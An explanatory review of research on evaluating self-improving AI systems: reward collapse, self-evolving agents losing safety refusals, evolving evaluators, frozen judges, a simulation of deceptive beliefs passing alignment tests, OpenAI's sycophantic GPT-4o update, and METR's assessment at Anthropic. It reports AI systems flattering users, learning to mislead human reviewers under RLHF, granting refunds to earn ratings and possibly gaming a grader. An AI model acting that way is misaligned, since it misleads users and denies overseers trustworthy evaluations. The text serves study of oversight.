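Training can fail even when every task has a reliable check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained two Qwen-2.5 models to write programs, with a reward of 1 for code that passed its tests and 0 for code that failed. In a single 200-update run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 updates and then fell to nearly zero. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed smaller rises and falls.

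The model had no judge to fool, and the reward fell along with the success rate. Lin attributes the collapse to training that narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards and weakened its broader programming ability. A developer would see this kind of collapse in the score but might not have time to react, because in the larger model's shorter runs, an average of 78% of the drop from the peak came in a single update.

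A common precaution, penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier version, did not help. Three successive rounds of 50 updates ended at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. Lin then tested other remedies over ten rounds of up to 20 updates, each continuing from the last.

| Remedy | Final success rate, 3B model | Final success rate, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
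| None | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| CARE: after a bad round, shorten the next one or reject the strategy | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Early stopping: continue from the previous round's best version and stop soon after the expected peak | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO: reward each answer relative to others for the same task | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

Each average comes from three to five runs, so most of the differences are uncertain. GRPO, which uses the same kind of group comparison as RLME, did not prevent scores from falling within rounds. The larger model still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of an average round. One of the three runs that combined GRPO with early stopping dropped to zero in the last round.

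After five rounds without a remedy, the larger model averaged 12.3% on one held-out set and 41.5% on another. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this gap, because an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets. Scores clearly rose and fell within training runs, but it is unclear how the remedies rank.

Early stopping also needs an outside check. Lin could use code tests to find the best version. In RLME, a model that has already collapsed gets the highest reward, so a developer who saved the version with the best reward would keep a collapsed model.

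A model's output can also become less varied when training uses no reward. The loss of rare patterns that Pu and colleagues describe can happen whenever each generation trains only on the previous one's output. If a pattern appears in 1% of the original data, a generated set of 200 examples has a 13% chance of missing it entirely (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and a model trained only on that set cannot learn it. Each new generation risks losing more of the remaining rare patterns, so the output becomes steadily more uniform. Keeping the original data in every training set prevents permanent loss because every generation can still learn from the rare examples.

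### Safety declines that nobody trained for

Checking a model's answers to maths problems doesn't test whether it still refuses dangerous requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that nobody had tried to make less safe, before and after the agents had improved themselves at ordinary work.

One coding agent spent three rounds working on SWE-bench Verified and storing lessons in its memory, while its weights stayed the same. With those lessons in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another system, an automatic search for a better way to organise coding work cut the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning design, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and combined them, but the combining step tended to pick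 the most detailed one, which for a malicious request could be the most dangerous.

Shao and colleagues also studied Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Its rewards come from running code, not from the model's opinion, but its safety, tested every 10 updates, still declined gradually over 200 updates. A customer-service agent with a memory changed much more suddenly. It behaved stably until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

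Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after self-improvement raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-improvement.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added an outside supervisor to two self-improving systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which one agent proposes tasks and another solves them. The supervisor, a separate Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, comments on the task, the reasoning, the output and the results of running the code. It can point out mistakes and risks but may not supply solutions. A summary of its comments goes into the agents' prompts for the next step.

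The comments are not part of the reward, so training does not directly optimize the agents for the supervisor's approval, whereas RLME directly optimized its generator for the evaluator's approval. The following table gives two safety measures for the model at the start, after ordinary self-play, and after self-play with ANCHOR. "Resistance" is how often a model avoids harmful shortcuts that past experience seems to reward.

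| Starting model and system | Successful attacks, % (lower is better) | Resistance, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6 → 24.1 → 22.5 | 53.7 → 58.5 → 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9 → 19.7 → 19.1 | 56.1 → 36.6 → 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2 → 21.1 → 16.2 | 58.5 → 53.7 → 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7 → 15.6 → 13.9 | 73.2 → 65.9 → 70.7 |
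| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 20.1 → 16.0 → 10.0 | 56.1 → 29.3 → 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 19.2 → 12.8 → 7.9 | 61.0 → 34.1 → 73.2 |

Compared with ordinary self-play, ANCHOR reduced successful attacks on all six models and improved resistance in five. But attacks still succeeded more often than at the start on two models, and resistance remained below its starting level on three. The resistance scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test of 41 cases. If so, the 14B and 4B models ended only one case below where they started.

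The safety gains came with modest drops in coding and maths ability. Compared with ordinary self-play, coding scores fell by 0.7 and 0.9 points on two models, and maths scores fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points on three. The other ability scores rose.

Part of the benefit came from fixed safety instructions, which need no supervisor. On the Qwen3-4B model, these instructions alone reduced the rate of successful attacks from 16.0% to 14.1%, while ANCHOR reduced it to 10.0%. Shi and colleagues also removed each kind of comment in turn on two of the models. Removing the feedback on code results did the most harm, lowering performance by an average of 14.3% across the five ability and safety measures, compared with 6.2% for removing comments on the model's thinking. The most useful feedback summarised how often the code had worked, which the supervisor learned from the system's verifier rather than judging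 it itself.

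## Evaluators that change with the agent: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable from round to round, but a self-improving system can reach the maximum score. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) searched for better AI writers of scientific papers using an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a good writer from a better one. Human reviewers had accepted only half of the real papers in the same dataset.

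Other tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no benchmark. A developer can instead test an AI reviewer against records of which papers people accepted and rejected, then use it to judge new papers. A learned evaluator can also use little compute, since a review can take a single model call, while testing a coding agent takes a full session of editing and tool use.

Changing the evaluator can cause criterion drift, where a fall in acceptances may reflect worse papers or just a stricter reviewer. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) allows a new evaluator only at set points in the run and after comparing it with the old one on fixed labels. By contrast, the agents in the SEAL experiments rewrote their own tests with no outside check. RQGM is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep adapting to one another just to survive.

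### When a new evaluator can take over

The RQGM keeps an archive of versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Each version is a folder of code containing agents that do the task, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta-agent that edits the folder, including its own code. The system chooses which version to modify next by the pooled success rate of each version and all its descendants, because a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

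A run is divided into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every task agent. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on a reference set, which differs by task.

| The agent's task | What the evaluator does | Reference set for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Write a scientific paper | Accepts or rejects it | Accept and reject decisions on real papers |
| Prove an Olympiad problem | Grades the proof from 0 to 7 | Grades that people gave to earlier proofs |
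| Solve Polyglot exercises | Reviews the code | Pull requests (proposed code changes) that people accepted or rejected |
| Solve DeepSWE tasks | Reviews the code | Code changes that passed or failed the benchmark's tests |

In the two coding tasks, executable tests also score the agent directly. The reviewer adds a second signal.

At the end of an epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy takes over. For an evaluator that has judged S reference items correctly and F incorrectly, this estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. An evaluator that judged 8 of 10 items correctly gets about 0.53, and one that judged 70 of 100 correctly gets about 0.62. The second wins despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more items. If there is a tie, the incumbent stays in place.

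When an evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and keeps the rest, such as results from executable tests. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely moved after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Rescoring takes time, so the system considers replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Total rescoring then grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than with the square of its length.

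This rule gives some protection against slow drift in the evaluator. If every comparison used the whole reference set, each replacement would raise the score on that set, so the system could not accept a series of slightly worse evaluators. In practice the system compares estimates, so a replacement can lower accuracy, but by at most 2η if no estimate is off by more than η. The search also reuses the same labels to choose evaluators throughout the run, so Iacob and colleagues measured the final evaluators on separate test items.

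### Coding and reward design

The main baseline, HGM-H, can rewrite the same kinds of agents with the same search method, but its evaluators stay fixed. On coding tasks it uses only the executable tests.

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long programming tasks. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort for the coder. The researchers then tested the best coder from each search on 28 held-out tasks.

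| Coder | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQGM | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| HGM-H | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in a simple standard harness | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

The set of tasks is small, and the lead over HGM-H is two tasks at low and medium effort and one at high effort. The lead also comes from a single search with each method.

The reviewer's verdicts probably don't explain much of this lead. The system changed its DeepSWE reviewer 11 times, but only three times before the search produced the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the code changes that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts gave the search almost no signal. Working on a reviewer may instead have helped by leading to edits that also improved the coder. Of the edits that changed code, 83% affected code that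 the coder and reviewer shared, or both roles at once. One early edit gave the reviewer a new way to study the project and the coder a checklist of required behaviour.

On Polyglot, the RQGM solved 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks and HGM-H solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The RQGM's clearer advantage was that its search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

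The reward-design experiment changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. An agent wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements as the robot learns. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, and a scoring rule outside the agent's control measured how well it walked. One version of the search kept this task throughout, while the other added an obstacle after 20 evaluations and a wider one after 50. The researchers then had the best agents write reward functions for a task the search had never used, jumping as high as possible.

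The robot's torso reached an average peak height of 0.365 metres with the changing tasks and 0.306 metres with the fixed ones. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five with fixed tasks. That difference in success rates is weak evidence on its own, because if the two failures had fallen at random among the ten searches, both would have landed in the fixed-task group 22% of the time.

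### Papers and proofs

The final test of paper writing used four AI reviewers. One came from Sakana's earlier work on automated research, one from the published Hyperagents code, one from the HGM-H search and one from the RQGM search. Each reviewer judged 100 papers from each writer.

| Writer | Sakana | Hyperagents | HGM-H | RQGM | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
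| RQGM, at similar search cost | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| RQGM, best of the longer search | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

The best RQGM writer still leads HGM-H when the RQGM reviewer is excluded, averaging 43.7% against 25.7%. But all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, and no person read the papers.

Proof writing went less well. The researchers tested each prover on 20 Olympiad problems, using three AI graders. They included IMO25, a hand-designed prover.

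| Prover | Average score out of 7 | Full marks, ProofAutoGrader | Full marks, HGM-H grader | Full marks, RQGM grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 | 4.07 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| RQGM, at moderate search cost | 3.73 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| RQGM, best of the longer search | 4.33 | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The three graders agree on how many proofs deserve full marks in the first three rows. They disagree only about the best RQGM prover, which the RQGM grader marks much more generously. Without that grader, the prover averages 4.03, slightly below IMO25's 4.08 but above HGM-H's 3.60. The RQGM grader could be right, since it matched human grades better than the others did, and the disagreement covers only three or four problems. But we would also expect this disagreement if the prover had learned to satisfy this particular grader. Human grading of those few proofs would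 help settle the question.

A separate experiment with a smaller budget tested whether the gains came from replacing the evaluator. The full system's best prover averaged 3.60, compared with 3.05 in a control where graders could evolve but the one guiding the search stayed fixed. The 95% intervals, 2.55 to 4.67 and 2.11 to 4.04, overlap heavily. The best graders from the two versions were nearly equal, matching human grades on 67.3% and 65.7% of 548 proofs.

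### Errors that the judge and the audit share

According to Chen and colleagues' equation, an audit whose grader shares a fraction λ of the judge's bias overstates improvement by λ times the growth in that bias. Suppose λ = 0.5 and each accepted change makes the judge overrate the system by another 2 points. Each change then adds 1 point to the audit's error, too little to notice in any single round. After ten changes, the bias has grown by 20 points and the audit overstates improvement by 10 points.

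Zhou's self-play study showed that judges from different model families can share errors. One model can also make different errors under different prompts, so the four paper reviewers don't necessarily share every bias, even though they all run on GPT-5.5. But nobody has measured how much their biases overlap, and some of the rise in acceptance could be a false gain.

### Comparing scores from two evaluators

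The DeepSWE run shows how far scores can move when the evaluator changes. The first replacement reviewer accepted about 96% of the code changes it judged during the search, and the last one accepted about 31%. In the executable tests, 89% of the first group of changes passed and 75% of the second. Without the tests, a developer might have concluded that the coders had become much worse.

A developer can separate the two effects by giving both evaluators the same frozen outputs, so that any difference in their verdicts comes from the evaluators. Iacob and colleagues had 337 code changes that both the last reviewer and an earlier one had judged. The earlier reviewers accepted 89% of the changes that passed the tests and 85% of those that failed, while the last reviewer accepted 47% and 19%, respectively.

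The comparison shows only that the last reviewer is much stricter, but the test results show that it is also more accurate. The average of its accuracy on good code and its accuracy on bad code is 64%, compared with 52% for its predecessors and 50% for guessing. It still rejects more than half of the good code. Such a comparison takes little extra computation because the RQGM stores old outputs and needs to run only the new evaluator on them.

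Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed reference set makes evaluators comparable with one another, but not the outputs they grade. A writer's acceptance rate under an old reviewer cannot be compared with its rate under a new one until somebody rescores the papers.

### What a reference set leaves out

A reference set checks an evaluator only on the kinds of cases it contains. The DeepSWE reviewers' score on the reference set rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but they still accepted nearly all the faulty code the search produced. The set came from three other models, and most of its failing examples were near misses that passed 91% of the tests on average. Only the last reviewer, which scored 0.48, rejected most of the faulty code from the search.

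The paper experiment has a similar gap. The HGM-H reviewer was the most accurate on held-out human papers, at 88%. It accepted 45% of those papers and 64% to 86% of the AI-written ones. The reference set contained only human papers, so it could not show whether the higher acceptance rate was justified.

Iacob and colleagues tried to correct the leniency by adding AI-written papers to the test for new reviewers. After a replacement, the papers that the old reviewer had accepted became examples to reject. The score for a new reviewer was then

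Q = ½ × accuracy on good human papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad human papers + ¼ × rejection rate on the AI-written papers.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the previous reviewer. Under the formula, a reviewer that raises its rejection rate for AI-written papers by 20 percentage points can lose up to 10 points of accuracy on good human papers without lowering its score.

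Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two sets of papers were equally good, which nobody checked. This part of the standard therefore rests on the researchers' assumption rather than on human judgements of the papers. Iacob and colleagues argue that fixed labels should eventually serve as a guardrail while other objectives improve the evaluator further. But here those objectives can outweigh accuracy on the labels, so a replacement evaluator can be accepted even if it is less accurate. Requiring every replacement to meet a minimum accuracy would limit that loss.

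### Freezing the judge after training

A developer can also let the judge evolve first and then freeze it. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must buy a product that fits a request. GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote a judge's code to improve its predictions of the true reward, using 500 recorded attempts at buying clothes. The researchers then picked the judge that did best on 300 further attempts and froze it.

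The frozen judge then guided 40 rounds of rewrites to an agent that shopped for other goods, such as garden and beauty products. It scored each new version and described the errors it found. The true rewards stayed hidden until the end. One comparison used a judge with a fixed, hand-written rubric, and in another, the model that proposed the changes also scored them. Each average covers five runs that started from a basic agent and were tested on new shopping tasks.

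| What guided the changes | Average reward | Fully correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing model's own scores | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Fixed-rubric judge | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Evolved and frozen judge | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The gain was smaller for agents that had already trained on clothing, at 0.695 compared with 0.670 for the fixed rubric.

Most of the benefit came from better feedback during the search. Choosing the truly best version at the end of every fixed-rubric run would have closed only about a tenth of the gap. In one case, an agent bought a rug of the right colour and price but the wrong size. The rubric judge identified the wrong size but also marked the purchase down for price, scoring it 0.32 instead of the true 0.83. The evolved judge scored it 0.83 and listed the size as the only fault. With the rubric judge's feedback, the agent's code might be changed to fix a price problem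 that didn't exist.

Freezing the evolved judge keeps scores from all 40 rounds on one scale, but the judge can still become less reliable as the agent changes. Its average error was 0.117 on clothing. On other goods, its average error was 0.168 for agents that the rubric judge had guided and 0.184 for agents that the evolved judge had guided. The rubric judge's error was the same for both groups, so the second group was not simply harder to judge. The evolved judge still picked the best available version at the end of every run.

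Teng and colleagues tested only cases in which the rule for the true reward stayed the same while the tasks changed. A frozen judge cannot adapt if people start to want something different. Freezing the judge's code may not keep the judge fixed if it calls a model on another company's servers, because the provider can update that model during the run.

### A simulation of updating the tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) offers some evidence that never improving the tests has a downside. The paper uses a computer simulation with no real language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how well it does on a test of alignment (good behaviour, as the testers see it) and another for its true value to the world. Models that do well on the test have more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive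 if it helps on the test but has negative true value.

In the simplest version, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

where ρ is the correlation between test result and true value. The share is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. With an unchanging test and ρ at 0, selection raised the share from 25% to an average of 34.7%. In a more complex version, Eicher let beliefs mutate between generations. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. Yet as selection grew stronger, average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

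Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value was 0.060 lower than with a fixed test. Gradually raising ρ, so that the test tracked true value better, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining new questions, rising ρ and mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122, with no clear change in test scores.

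Eicher did not test the three changes in pairs, so the result does not show that new questions were necessary. The simulation raises ρ by changing a number, but a real developer would need an outside measure of true value, such as human labels, to know whether a new test tracked that value better than the old one.

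## Human review as the anchor: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People can disagree about whether a new version of a system is better. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings of its answers. It did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

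OpenAI's staff chose the changes and rewards for this update and decided when to release it, so it was not a case of autonomous self-improvement. But the process had the same parts as an improvement loop. User ratings were part of the development signal, the update was the candidate, the existing GPT-4o was the incumbent, and the launch was the promotion. A self-improving system that relied on the same kinds of human judgement could go wrong in the same way, perhaps with nobody watching closely enough to stop it.

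### From reward to rollback

OpenAI described the episode twice, briefly in late April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To update GPT-4o, the company tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer on whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it.

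The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing each change separately can miss this. To take invented numbers, suppose a frank answer normally scores 5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

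Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

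The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could recover this quickly because it had kept the previous version. But a rollback cannot retract responses that users have already read, and OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

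### Users, testers and decision-makers

Three groups of people judged the update, and each had different evidence.

| Who | What they judged | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Answers they received in ordinary use | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | The version as a whole, after long hands-on sessions | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| People deciding on the launch | Test results, the user trial and the testers' remarks | Release it |

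The user trial was not a fully independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. The people in the trial may have been different, but users in general can favour agreeable answers. In Chen and colleagues' equation for audits, λ was probably close to 1, in which case the trial would have counted extra flattery as improvement, just as the reward did. A larger trial would have reduced random error but not this bias.

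The testers had a better view of the model's overall manner, but none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The people deciding on the launch therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease. They went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

That verdict is easier to reach in hindsight. OpenAI does not disclose how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. One case can't show how much weight such doubts deserve. A developer could find out by recording each tester's judgment before every launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

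### Why ratings of single answers reward flattery

Suppose half of the business plans people show an assistant are good. A frank assistant praises 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so a plan it praises has an 82% chance of being good (0.45 / 0.55). A flattering assistant praises 99% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. Its praise means almost nothing, because a plan it praises has only a 52% chance of being good (0.495 / 0.945).

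Someone rating a single answer cannot see this difference. Both assistants may give the same reply to a good plan. If the plan is bad, the person who wrote it usually doesn't know that yet, and praise is pleasant to read. The fault is in how the assistant's answers vary with the quality of the plans, so finding it requires comparing many answers.

Ratings of single replies can also miss a fault that builds up over time. A user who complains about a colleague might get a sympathetic reply and reasonably give it a thumbs-up. After 20 such conversations, in which the assistant has never raised the colleague's side, the user may be much angrier than at the start, even though every reply earned a good rating. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in April, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

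### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change was to commit to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

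A test for sycophancy should catch the same fault next time, but it won't catch a fault that nobody has thought of. Hands-on testing might catch such a fault. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, whereas a thumbs-down rating doesn't include a reason. But people who volunteer to try a new version may not be typical users.

OpenAI's April plans included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and letting users choose among several personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction directly addresses the reliance on short-term feedback. Letting users choose a personality is less clearly a remedy, since some may choose the flattering one. Both accounts describe intentions, so they are not evidence of how well the new process works.

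### Reviewers who are fooled, inconsistent or outnumbered

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, can make the model better at persuading reviewers without making it more accurate. Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems from models with and without this training. With the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The study used older models and hurried reviewers, so these figures may not apply to experts with more time.

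People can also change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool for writing and checking grading criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their view of what the criteria should be. This criterion drift is often useful, because a reviewer may not realise that long replies are a nuisance until she has read a dozen. But it also makes her early marks hard to compare with her later ones. A developer can measure the drift by mixing some old replies, unlabelled, into each new batch and checking whether they get the same marks.

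Experts disagree with one another even when they use the same review form. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent a set of papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. At that rate, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they agree on only half of those, each accepts about 12 papers that the other rejects, which makes about 24 disagreements in 100 decisions. A self-improvement loop that promoted candidates based on one such committee's decisions would often promote them by luck.

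The amount of work to review is also a problem. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author with AI can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. He also points out that reviewers have long taken clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, a shortcut that fails once good prose takes no effort. Companies face a similar imbalance. A 2026 study of one firm's "2x mandate" is titled *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

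Sampling helps with some faults. If a fault appears in 1% of replies, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she must read 299. Reading that many for each new version in a loop of 200 rounds would mean nearly 60,000 replies, or about 1,000 hours at a minute each. She would also have to recognise the fault, which is difficult if each reply looks fine on its own.

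Sampling works much less well for single events, such as one edit that removes a security check. If reviewers read a random tenth of all edits, they have a one-in-ten chance of seeing that one. It therefore makes sense to review every edit to permissions, tests or logs and sample only the rest.

### Authors grade agents on their own research questions

Careful review by the right experts can avoid several of these problems, though it has drawbacks. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have looked up or memorised the findings.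 The graders had spent months on the same questions, so a plausible but shallow answer was less likely to impress them.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. Its job was to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference. The human authors helped set the budget but gave no hints about promising approaches.

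They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their opening ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up on them too soon and drew conclusions the evidence did not support. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model that did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The authors also found both papers very hard to read, so agents do not yet produce fluent academic prose quite as easily as Kostakos suggests.

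A separate copy of the model graded each of the agents' drafts and had access only to the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also used outside AI reviewing tools. Over at least 15 rounds of revision, the self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts.

| Paper | Human expert's objection | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
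| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Tables | The conclusion goes far beyond a few experiments | Six hand-designed statistics cannot show that no advantage exists |

The self-reviews, however, mostly recommended a "weak reject" for papers the experts thought nowhere near acceptable, and they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside AI tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

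A gate that used the self-reviews would have stopped both papers without human help. But this doesn't show that the AI reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A simple first check would be to run the same reviewer on the human authors' own papers.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The paper discloses that some members of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A further run on the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same failures, and its self-reviews also rejected the drafts. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. But each paper takes an expert days to review, so this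 kind of check suits occasional audits better than every round of a loop.

### METR's reviewers inside Anthropic

Outside experts cannot judge work that a company does not show them. In August 2026 Anthropic let in reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

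METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data also covered unreleased models, including three that had finished training since July.

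METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The supporting benchmark estimates use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
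| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on the open-ended work that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

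METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

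METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the small sample and the wording of a staff survey.

Access to private documents also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. It thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

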